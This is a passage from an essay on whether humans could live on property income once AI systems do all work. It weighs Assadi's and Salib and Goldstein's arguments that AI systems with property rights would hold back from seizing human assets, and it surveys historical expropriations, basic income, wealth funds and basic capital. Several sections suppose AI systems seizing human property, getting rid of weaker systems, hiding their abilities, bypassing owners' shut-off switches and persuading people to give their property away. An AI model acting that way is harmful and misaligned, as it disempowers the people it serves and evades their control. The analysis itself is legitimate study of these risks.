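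Assadi illustrates the argument with Alaska, whose property is worth about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else's property would then look unsafe. But Alaska is an easy case, because other Americans would gain only about $3,000 each and most of them can imagine being Alaskan.

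Assadi also addresses the worry that AI systems might cooperate in ways that humans can't follow, and so leave humans out, as humans leave out ants. The main reason people don't trade with ants, Assadi replies, is that they can't talk to them. A huge difference in sophistication also need not lead to theft. A man who sells ice cream on a beach understands very little of how Amazon works, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. But under full automation AI systems would run the police and the courts, and Amazon runs neither.

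### Why Salib and Goldstein need humans to work

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want to give AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, but for a different reason. They start from a situation in which humans and AI systems with conflicting goals can each try to disempower the other. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems hold back |
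|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| Humans hold back | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Contracts let the two sides trade instead of attacking each other. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won with a successful attack.

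Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. That is too optimistic. If the value of each trade to a side is 5 percent lower than that of the one before, even endless trade is worth only 60 (3 ÷ 0.05). Trade beats attack only if this decline is below 0.06 percent per trade, which is plausible for daily trades but not for yearly ones. In an earlier draft, Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well.

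The larger difficulty for rentiers is that trade requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would stop protecting people if human labour lost its value to AI systems, but they think it might keep some value because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. An AI system that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since they can do the work without using chips. If it was short of energy, it would do better to take the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

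Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, doubts that comparative advantage would help human workers much. Unlike a lawyer, an AI system can copy itself, so taking on another task costs only as much as running another copy. If AI systems did most jobs as cheaply as they now write routine advertising copy, human wages could fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. At that price, the trouble of dealing with slow human workers could stop anyone from hiring them. A shortage of chips would make extra copies expensive, so the outcome depends heavily on how long such a shortage lasted.

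Under full automation, humans have no work to sell. They could still sell assets, but Salib and Goldstein expect this to protect them only until the AI systems have bought what they want. Leasing assets would make the trade last longer, but it wouldn't give AI systems a reason to spare the owner. They would lose a worker's labor by getting rid of the worker, but they could get rid of a landlord and keep using the land without paying rent. Rentiers therefore need an argument like Assadi's, which holds even if they have nothing to offer.

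Salib and Goldstein cite one experiment that does concern ownership, in which Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. This made them more likely to vote for peace. Owning assets that would lose value in a conflict may therefore change what people support, even if they never work with the other side. AI systems that held shares in the same companies as humans might respond similarly, though voting for peace is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a chance to take someone's property.

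### Whether "does no work" is a clean dividing line

In the interview, Filan objected to the second step on the grounds that AI systems could separate owners who do something useful from owners who do not. If everyone understood that only useless owners would lose their property, useful owners would have nothing to fear and would keep working and investing.

Assadi answered by imagining three generations of AI systems, A, B and C, each more capable than the last. Humans do no work, while all three generations do. The A systems see that they too will be useless one day and will then have only their savings. A rule that useless owners lose everything would be bad for anyone who plans to retire. The C systems might never become obsolete, but if they seized human property, the A and B systems could refuse to work for them or demand higher wages. Filan pointed out that the C systems could get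 rid of the weaker systems and use the freed computers to run more copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker systems might destroy their computers first, and that small, cheap systems might always be the best choice for simple jobs.

The reply works only if AI systems expect to become obsolete. Filan suggested that developers could design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, which evolution did not do for human brains. An AI system that could keep upgrading itself to the newest model would never need to retire. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, but didn't want the argument to depend on that possibility.

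AI systems could also draw the line between humans and AI systems, and an obsolete AI system would still be on the AI side. Assadi thinks this line is less natural than it looks, because humans and AI systems would work together in many organisations, and adds that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war. Denying AI systems rights would make the line more obvious. Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who became Haiti's first emperor, ordered the killing of the French who remained there in 1804, after the slave revolt.

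Many humans expect AI systems to surpass them, so they could already follow Assadi's reasoning. Filan observed that people don't spare pigs in order to set a good example for AI. Assadi replied that most people have never thought of this, and that pigs don't respect anyone's rights in return. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk, who have certainly thought about it, still eat meat. This is only weak evidence about how AI systems would behave, but it suggests that people's fear of someday being treated the same way may not outweigh something they want now.

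### How strong the fear would have to be

Suppose a group of AI systems owns 10 units of wealth and could take 1 unit from humans at no direct cost. The seizure might encourage others to do the same, which would raise the group's own risk of losing everything. Each extra percentage point of risk reduces its expected wealth by 0.1 units, so it should refrain only if the seizure raises its risk by more than 10 percentage points. That threshold falls to about 9.1 points if the group would also lose the unit it had taken.

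A group that felt completely safe could still lose from slower growth. Suppose its wealth would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year, but the seizure frightens other owners into investing less, and growth falls to 19 percent. If the seizure makes the group 10 percent richer at first, it will be poorer than it would otherwise have been after a little over eleven years. This helps Assadi's case, because even a small loss of confidence would eventually cost a patient group more than it had gained.

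But one AI system's restraint doesn't protect humans from the others. Filan suggested that each system might have, say, a 0.5 percent chance of trying to seize property, and that once one had tried, the rest would have less reason to hold back. If 100 systems decided independently, the chance that at least one tried would be 39 percent (1 − 0.995^100). With 500 systems it would be 92 percent. Assadi's argument requires many AI systems that own property, because a lone system would have nobody to fear, but each additional one might also attempt a seizure. Assadi replied that AI systems could police one another to protect the system as a whole. However, each would still prefer to leave the policing to others.

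### When one group lost its property and others kept theirs

Both calculations assume that other owners would react to the seizure. Assadi supports this with the example of War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry, took peasants' grain and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. In the interview with Filan, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. The civil war caused part of this collapse. War Communism also threatened nearly every owner, so we need cases of selective expropriation to see how other owners react when a government picks out one group.

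In 1535 English monasteries owned perhaps a fifth of the country's landed wealth. The next year, Parliament gave Henry VIII the smaller ones, those with incomes below £200 a year. The Act praised the larger monasteries, whose abbots sat in the House of Lords and did not block it. By 1540 the king had taken the larger monasteries too, with all their property. Most monks received small pensions.

Other landowners did not panic. Many bought monastic land from the Crown, which gave them a reason to defend the seizure. When Mary I brought England back under the pope's authority in 1554, Parliament made sure the buyers could keep their land. The government had also honoured existing leases and many of the monasteries' debts, so tenants and creditors had less to complain about. The next owners to lose their property were other religious bodies, such as the chantries, which paid priests to pray for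 the dead and were seized in the 1540s.

The abbots of the larger monasteries were in much the same position as Assadi's A systems. They were richer and more powerful than the first victims and had good reason to expect the same treatment later, but any fear they felt didn't save anyone.

The abolition of slavery also ended one kind of property and left the rest secure, though nobody should ever have been allowed to own people. In 1833 the British Parliament voted £20 million for slave owners, about 40 percent of a year's government spending, and nothing for the roughly 800,000 people they had enslaved. The owners and their allies in Parliament had argued that abolition without compensation would threaten all property. Fear that other property would be taken next helped the slave owners get compensation, but it did not prevent abolition.

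American slave owners had less bargaining power because they had lost a war. In 1860 the market value of the country's 4 million enslaved people was roughly $3 billion, more than that of all its railways and factories. The federal government compensated some owners in Washington, D.C., but almost none elsewhere. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, banned such payments, and the same section guaranteed the government's own debt. Holders of US bonds could see that their claims were protected, and investors put enormous sums into American railways over the next few years.

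Humans who own AI systems could be in a similar position to the slave owners. AI systems with goals of their own could declare that ownership void but guarantee all other property, and owners of land and bonds might feel no less safe than before. Assadi's proposal reduces this danger because humans would already have given up owning AI systems.

Assadi also discusses two colonial cases. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American nations to take up a kind of farming that needed less land, so that the United States could acquire the rest. The Cherokee did so, and in 1827 they adopted a constitution modelled on the American one. Georgia nevertheless gave their land to settlers by lottery, and in 1838 the army expelled about 16,000 of them, perhaps 4,000 of whom died. Assadi argues that the removal was irrational even on selfish grounds, because it taught other nations not to trust American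 offers and so made later wars worse.

That may be true of the United States as a whole, but the settlers who won land in the lottery did not bear most of the cost of those wars. The Cherokee lost their land despite having two of the protections people hope would save human rentiers. They were productive farmers, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on their land.

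The other colonial case is Tasmania, which Assadi considers the most plausible example of a total seizure that made sense for those who carried it out. British settlers fought Aboriginal Tasmanians in the 1820s and early 1830s, and the colonial government then moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. Assadi says negotiation was impossible because there were no Tasmanian authorities. But a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded many survivors to surrender, partly through promises the government did not keep. Descendants of the Aboriginal Tasmanians still live in Tasmania, but the settlers kept the land and went on investing in sheep.

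Seizures of property did spread fear in Portugal, in a case that Salib and Goldstein take from the historian Pieter Emmer. The Inquisition seized the assets of rich merchants whom it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent these merchants money could not recover it and became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. They were probably less afraid of the Inquisition itself than of losing what its victims owed them. AI systems that were owed money by humans might likewise object if other AI systems seized those humans' property, unless the systems that seized it also took over the debts, as Henry VIII's government often did.

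Economists and political scientists have modelled the same problem for dictators, with conflicting results. In a model by Dan Cao and Roger Lagunoff, described by the American Economic Association, an autocrat would like to seize a great deal for his supporters once and then make property secure. Without independent courts, he can't convince anyone that he will stop, which supports Assadi. *If You're Against Them You're With Us* (Albertus and Menaldo 2012) describes a ruler whose supporters fear that he will side with the old elite. In its appendix, *A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation*, he proves his loyalty by taking the elite's property, which makes his supporters feel safer. AI systems that doubted one another's loyalty might seize human property for the same reason. *On the Political Economy of Autocratic Land Reform* argues that an autocrat can also confiscate land and hand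 it out to win support and reduce opposition.

These cases are evidence against treating the second step of Assadi's argument as a general rule. Other owners often stayed calm when they could see that they did not belong to the group under attack, and when they lost no money from the attack. Humans would be easier to tell apart from AI systems than monks were from landowners.

### Many AI systems, slow change and imperfect coordination

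Assadi limits the argument to futures with many AI systems that have different abilities, because a single system that could do everything itself would have no reason to care what other owners thought. AI must also develop gradually, so that AI systems save and invest under human law long before they could overthrow it. Assadi sees a 5 to 10 percent chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves very quickly without new chips. Assadi's evidence for slow change includes the uneven abilities of AI systems, but some examples from January 2026, such as trouble with booking flights, are already out of date.

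The remaining condition is that AI systems find it hard to act together. If they could all agree on how to divide human property and be certain that none would break the agreement, none would need to fear losing its own property next. Assadi expects them to coordinate better than humans but not perfectly, since they may hide their abilities and can't easily prove what they will do later. Two parties could build a "treaty bot", an AI system that enforces their agreement, but one of them might secretly give it a flaw to exploit. The condition would be much less likely to hold if copies of a few systems owned most of the property, since copies may reason alike and trust one another.

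If AI systems obeyed whoever commanded them, only the commanders would have to fear that their own property would be taken next. There might be just a few of them, and they could easily agree to respect one another's property but not everyone else's. In the interview with Filan, Assadi guessed that the risk of human extinction or something similar would be 5 to 10 percent if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they did not.

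Many economists assume secure property rights without arguing for them and then calculate wages or growth, as Kulveit complains in the February 2026 essay. Like Lermen, Kulveit stresses that property is only as secure as the power behind it, so anyone who takes it for granted is also assuming something about who will rule. Kulveit adds that if an analysis makes ten such assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 percent (0.6^10).

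One of Kulveit's examples is Trammell and Patel's essay, which predicts that owners of capital will receive almost all income. A reader objected that Kulveit had not shown how such predictions would fail. The reader has a point, because this prediction doesn't depend on who owns the capital. But people who want to know whether they could live on their shares need to know who will own those shares.

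Assadi at least tries to explain why property would survive, but Kulveit questions two other assumptions that matter to the explanation. Market models assume that we can count the owners, but AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, so a hundred owners who fear seizure might become one that doesn't. Economists also tend to treat people's preferences as fairly stable, whereas Kulveit compares humans among much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old whose parents can usually change what the child wants. If AI systems persuaded people to give their property away, nobody would have seized anything, so other owners would have no reason to fear being next.

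## What legal form human claims on AI production could take

Human claims on AI production could take several forms. One is shares that people cannot sell, which a law could grant to stop them from giving their property away. Trammell and Ho, who work at Epoch AI, rank the main proposals by how much control people would have over the capital that provides their income, such as robots, computers and the firms that own these machines.

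### From donations to shut-off switches

Philanthropy would give recipients the least control. The owners of the robots would donate money every year because the other owners would stop cooperating with anyone who didn't. The payments would end if the owners agreed to drop the custom. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy.

Under a universal basic income, the government taxes the economy and pays everyone cash. Recipients can influence the capital only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate firms, and a legislature can end the payments by changing the budget.

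A sovereign wealth fund owns shares on behalf of the state, which pays out the dividends or spends them on public services. The state can vote its shares, and it still receives dividends if a firm moves abroad. But politicians can divert the income, as they did in Alaska, and managers can lose the capital, as they did in Nauru.

Universal basic capital gives each citizen income-bearing assets. Firms pay citizens directly, so a government could stop the income only by seizing or taxing private property. Trammell and Ho admit that control is hard to rank on a single scale. A fund with a large block of votes might influence a firm more than millions of citizens with a few shares each.

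In the most direct form, citizens would own particular machines and have a device to direct them, shut them down or even destroy them. Trammell and Ho use these "kill switches" to show what direct control would mean, but concede that the idea might sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous.

Trammell and Ho think control over capital may matter because of how workers won political power. Industrial employers needed literate workers who lived close together in cities, and such workers could organise strikes. If robots did all the work, nobody could strike, but people able to switch off their capital could withhold that instead. They also give the opposing argument, that rich countries already support elderly and disabled people without needing their labour. If that can continue, a basic income might be enough.

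A switch would give owners only limited leverage. The couple who shut down their robots would lose their income, just as strikers lose their wages, so the threat would work only if many people acted together. The threat would also weaken over time unless new machines had switches too. In an economy growing by 20 percent a year, the original machines would make up only about a sixth of the capital after ten years, even if none wore out. If AI systems obeyed a commander, switches might still make that commander hesitate, but AI systems with goals of their own would probably have built the machines and might know how to bypass the switches.

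### Taxing tokens, machines and their owners

A basic income needs a tax that still raises money when wages have disappeared. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models read and write. At a rate of 10 percent, an AI company would pay the government 10 cents for each dollar's worth of tokens it sold. The cloud company that ran the model would count the tokens. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

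Irwin and colleagues designed the tax for a period when humans are still the main consumers, and they would exempt sales from one business to another. Under full automation, most AI work might be for other AI-run firms, which would leave little to tax.

In a survey of redistributive policies published in September 2026, Growiec and colleagues identify another weakness of token taxes. They compare futures in which AI remains a tool, automates some essential tasks, or automates all of them. In the last case, software becomes plentiful and most income goes to the owners of computers and robots. If the share of output that pays for AI software fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, a 10 percent token tax would raise 0.1 percent of output instead of 1 percent.

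The survey favours either basic capital or a basic income financed by a tax on capital. Basic capital grows automatically with the capital stock, whereas a government has to keep raising a basic income, and capital owners would have reason to lobby against each increase. A capital tax also gives owners a reason to move their wealth abroad. Governments could instead sell permits for building robots and computers and share the proceeds among citizens. They would collect the money before anyone built the machines, which would make evasion harder. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* proposes giving AI systems property rights and taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AI systems hold them.

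Growiec and colleagues also describe a future in which AI systems seize all the capital, and they accept that their policies would then be irrelevant. The rest of their analysis assumes that humanity avoids this. They therefore rank the policies by how evenly each would spread income if a government could still enforce it, which gives little guidance on which would be hardest to abolish.

### Why a tax has to be believable

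How a tax on capital affects saving depends on what people expect later governments to do. *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel 2024) starts from two famous results in economics. Before anyone has saved, a government may do best to promise never to tax savings, because the promise encourages people to save. Once they have saved, it can do best by taking all the savings and redistributing them, since a tax cannot discourage saving that has already happened. People can foresee this, so they may not believe the promise.

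A government could try to impose a large levy once and promise never to repeat it. Japan imposed such a levy in 1946–47, with a top rate of 90 percent, but economists usually doubt that governments can make the promise convincing in normal times. A constitutional ban on repeating the levy would not guarantee the promise, because later governments can reinterpret or ignore it.

Hemel argues that savers may also doubt that a very low tax will last. If inequality keeps growing, rich people may expect voters to demand a large levy eventually. If savers pay no tax now but see a 20 percent chance of losing half their wealth later, their expected loss is 10 percent. If a 5 percent tax reduced inequality enough to lower that chance to 4 percent, their expected loss, including the tax, would be only about 7 percent, and they might save more. Hemel cautions that inequality can also make a levy less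 likely, because very rich people may gain enough political influence to block it.

Under full automation, governments might no longer need to encourage people to save, because AI-run firms could finance their own growth. That would make it easier to tax a few rich owners and pay everyone an income, but it would also remove an economic reason not to tax ordinary families' shares.

### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

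The United States already has a small version of basic capital. Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts in children's names, opened in July 2026. According to ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026), parents signed up 10 million children, and the Treasury then enrolled another 60 million automatically. The government contributes $1,000 for each child born between 2025 and 2028. Children gain access to the money at 18 and can spend it on things such as university or a house. The idea has support from both parties.

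Trump Accounts still hold far too little to live on. *Trump Accounts hit major milestone as family contributions surpass $1 billion* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that they held more than $9 billion in late November, which is about $130 per child. *Trump Accounts* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that only about one in four eligible children had received the $1,000, since an adult first has to claim the account. If $1,000 grew by 7 percent a year after inflation, it would be worth about $3,400 when the child turned 18, which at 4 percent would pay about $135 a year. *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that SpaceX and Elon Musk have promised two SpaceX shares to every active account.

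Politicians have also proposed funds that would own part of the AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund and Anthropic would not take part. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). That stake would be worth about $125 per American at the $850 billion valuation given in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

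Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the big AI companies. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) puts the resulting fund at $7 trillion, or about $20,000 per American. Spending 3 percent of it a year, as Norway's guideline allows, would pay each person about $600. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey that found broad support for a transfer on this scale. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne calls for a National AI Dividend Fund.

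A public stake would make the government both owner and regulator, a conflict of interest that Abdullahi raises. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership.

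People can also buy shares in listed AI companies, but few people own many shares. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for American share ownership, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. Ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated.

### One couple under three schemes

Suppose the couple who live on $60,000 a year receive all of it from a single scheme.

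If the couple's $60,000 is a basic income, the legislature can vote to end it before the next payment. They have no asset to sell, and their only remedy is to vote for somebody else. A government could also leave the payment at $60,000 while the economy grew by 20 percent a year. After ten years, the payment would be about a sixth as large relative to total output.

If a couple's $60,000 a year comes from a wealth fund that pays out 4 percent annually, about $1.5 million of the fund's capital supports them. A government that took a third of the fund to cover a deficit would reduce their income to $40,000, and a later government would need new money to restore it. If managers lost nine-tenths of the fund, as Nauru's did, the couple would get $6,000.

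If the couple own $1.5 million of shares themselves, neither a budget vote nor a raid on the fund affects them. But they might sell half to pay for medical treatment, or to buy something worthless that a persuasive AI adviser recommended. They would then have $30,000 a year and no wages to help them buy the shares back.

A ban on selling would protect the couple from their own mistakes, but they could also lose income without selling anything. Suppose the firm's AI managers issued one new share for every two existing ones and gave the new shares to a business the managers controlled. The couple would own the same number of shares, but their part of the same total dividend would fall from $60,000 to $40,000. If the business had paid full price, the firm could have invested the money and the couple might have lost nothing. To object to such a deal, the couple would have to know a fair price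 for the shares.

### The case for and against spreading ownership by law

The simplest objection to basic capital is that people could buy capital themselves. Trammell and Ho point out that anyone with a basic income could spend part of it on shares, bonds or a family farm. Someone who preferred to rely on future payments could spend it all on other things. A government that gives people shares they cannot sell decides for them how much financial security they should want, but a parent with a sick child might reasonably want the money now.

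Cost is a bigger obstacle today. Paying every American $30,000 a year from a 4 percent return would take $750,000 of capital per person, or about $255 trillion in total, which is more than all American households own. A government could start small and let the holdings grow, but families who lost their wages early might need support long before the accounts could provide it.

Taking shares from existing owners could also discourage people from starting companies. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a one-in-five chance of being worth $700 million. It is worth $140 million on average, so investors will fund it. If they expect the state to take half of any successful company, the project is worth only $70 million to them, and they will not fund it. Cameron argues that technology companies are a poor fit for the model used in Norway and Alaska, where the state shares income from natural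 resources. The damage would be smaller if a government took shares only once and investors believed it would not do so again, but Hemel explains why they might not believe that.

Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might still provide capital instead of cash. People who are used to earning wages may save too little. If a few people own most of the capital, they can endanger everyone else, especially if they could turn robots into an army. A large fund can also invest in private firms that are closed to small savers, and manage the money more cheaply.

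The argument about saving too little becomes much stronger under full automation, because nobody could earn back what they had wasted. This seems a good reason to restrict sales of at least the capital people need to live on. The objection about incentives weakens, because AI systems would do the inventing and AI-run firms might need no human investors. But human founders and savers still matter during the transition, so a government would have to spread ownership without driving them away.

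### How each form meets the conditions

| Form | Justification | Control over the payer | Enforcement | Honest management | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Generosity | None | Donors pressure one another | Donors decide what to report | Whatever donors choose |
| Basic income | Birthright or need | Votes | The state must collect the tax | Tax collectors must find the profits | Set by legislators |
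| Wealth fund | Public ownership | Votes, and shares the state controls | Courts must protect the fund | Fund managers and firms | Depends on returns and withdrawals |
| Basic capital | Private ownership | Votes, and shares people control | Courts must protect each person's shares | Firms' managers | Grows with capital unless diluted |
| Capital with switches | Private ownership | The power to stop some machines | Owners can act alone if the switch works | Whoever builds the switches | Same as basic capital |

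Basic capital does best on control and probably on justification, since people tend to see a shareholder as an owner and a recipient of benefits as a dependant. It does little to keep managers honest. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes companies that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would have to own. Its main aim is to settle who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. The rule could also limit dilution, because AI systems would hold property through companies with human owners. But Arbel and colleagues expect such a company to pursue the goals of its AI managers, so a human owner could have much the same trouble with managers as a Jamaican planter living in Britain.

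Basic capital also has the problem that preventing people from selling it would make it easier to expropriate. Growiec and colleagues want people's holdings to be non-transferable, since otherwise a few buyers would soon own most of them. But a special share that only humans could hold and nobody could buy would be easy to cancel without alarming other owners. The samurai's bonds were safer because banks had come to rely on them.

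One compromise is to lock the account instead of the share. People would hold the same shares as other owners, including any AI systems that owned property, but could not withdraw them freely. Because the shares would be the same, other shareholders' vigilance would still help protect people from dishonest managers.

A government can still seize the accounts. In 2008 Argentina nationalised the private pension accounts of more than 9 million people, worth roughly $25–30 billion, and promised them state pensions instead. Many of the accounts held ordinary Argentine shares. Share prices fell sharply when the government announced the plan, but other investors kept their shares. Congress approved the takeover within about a month.
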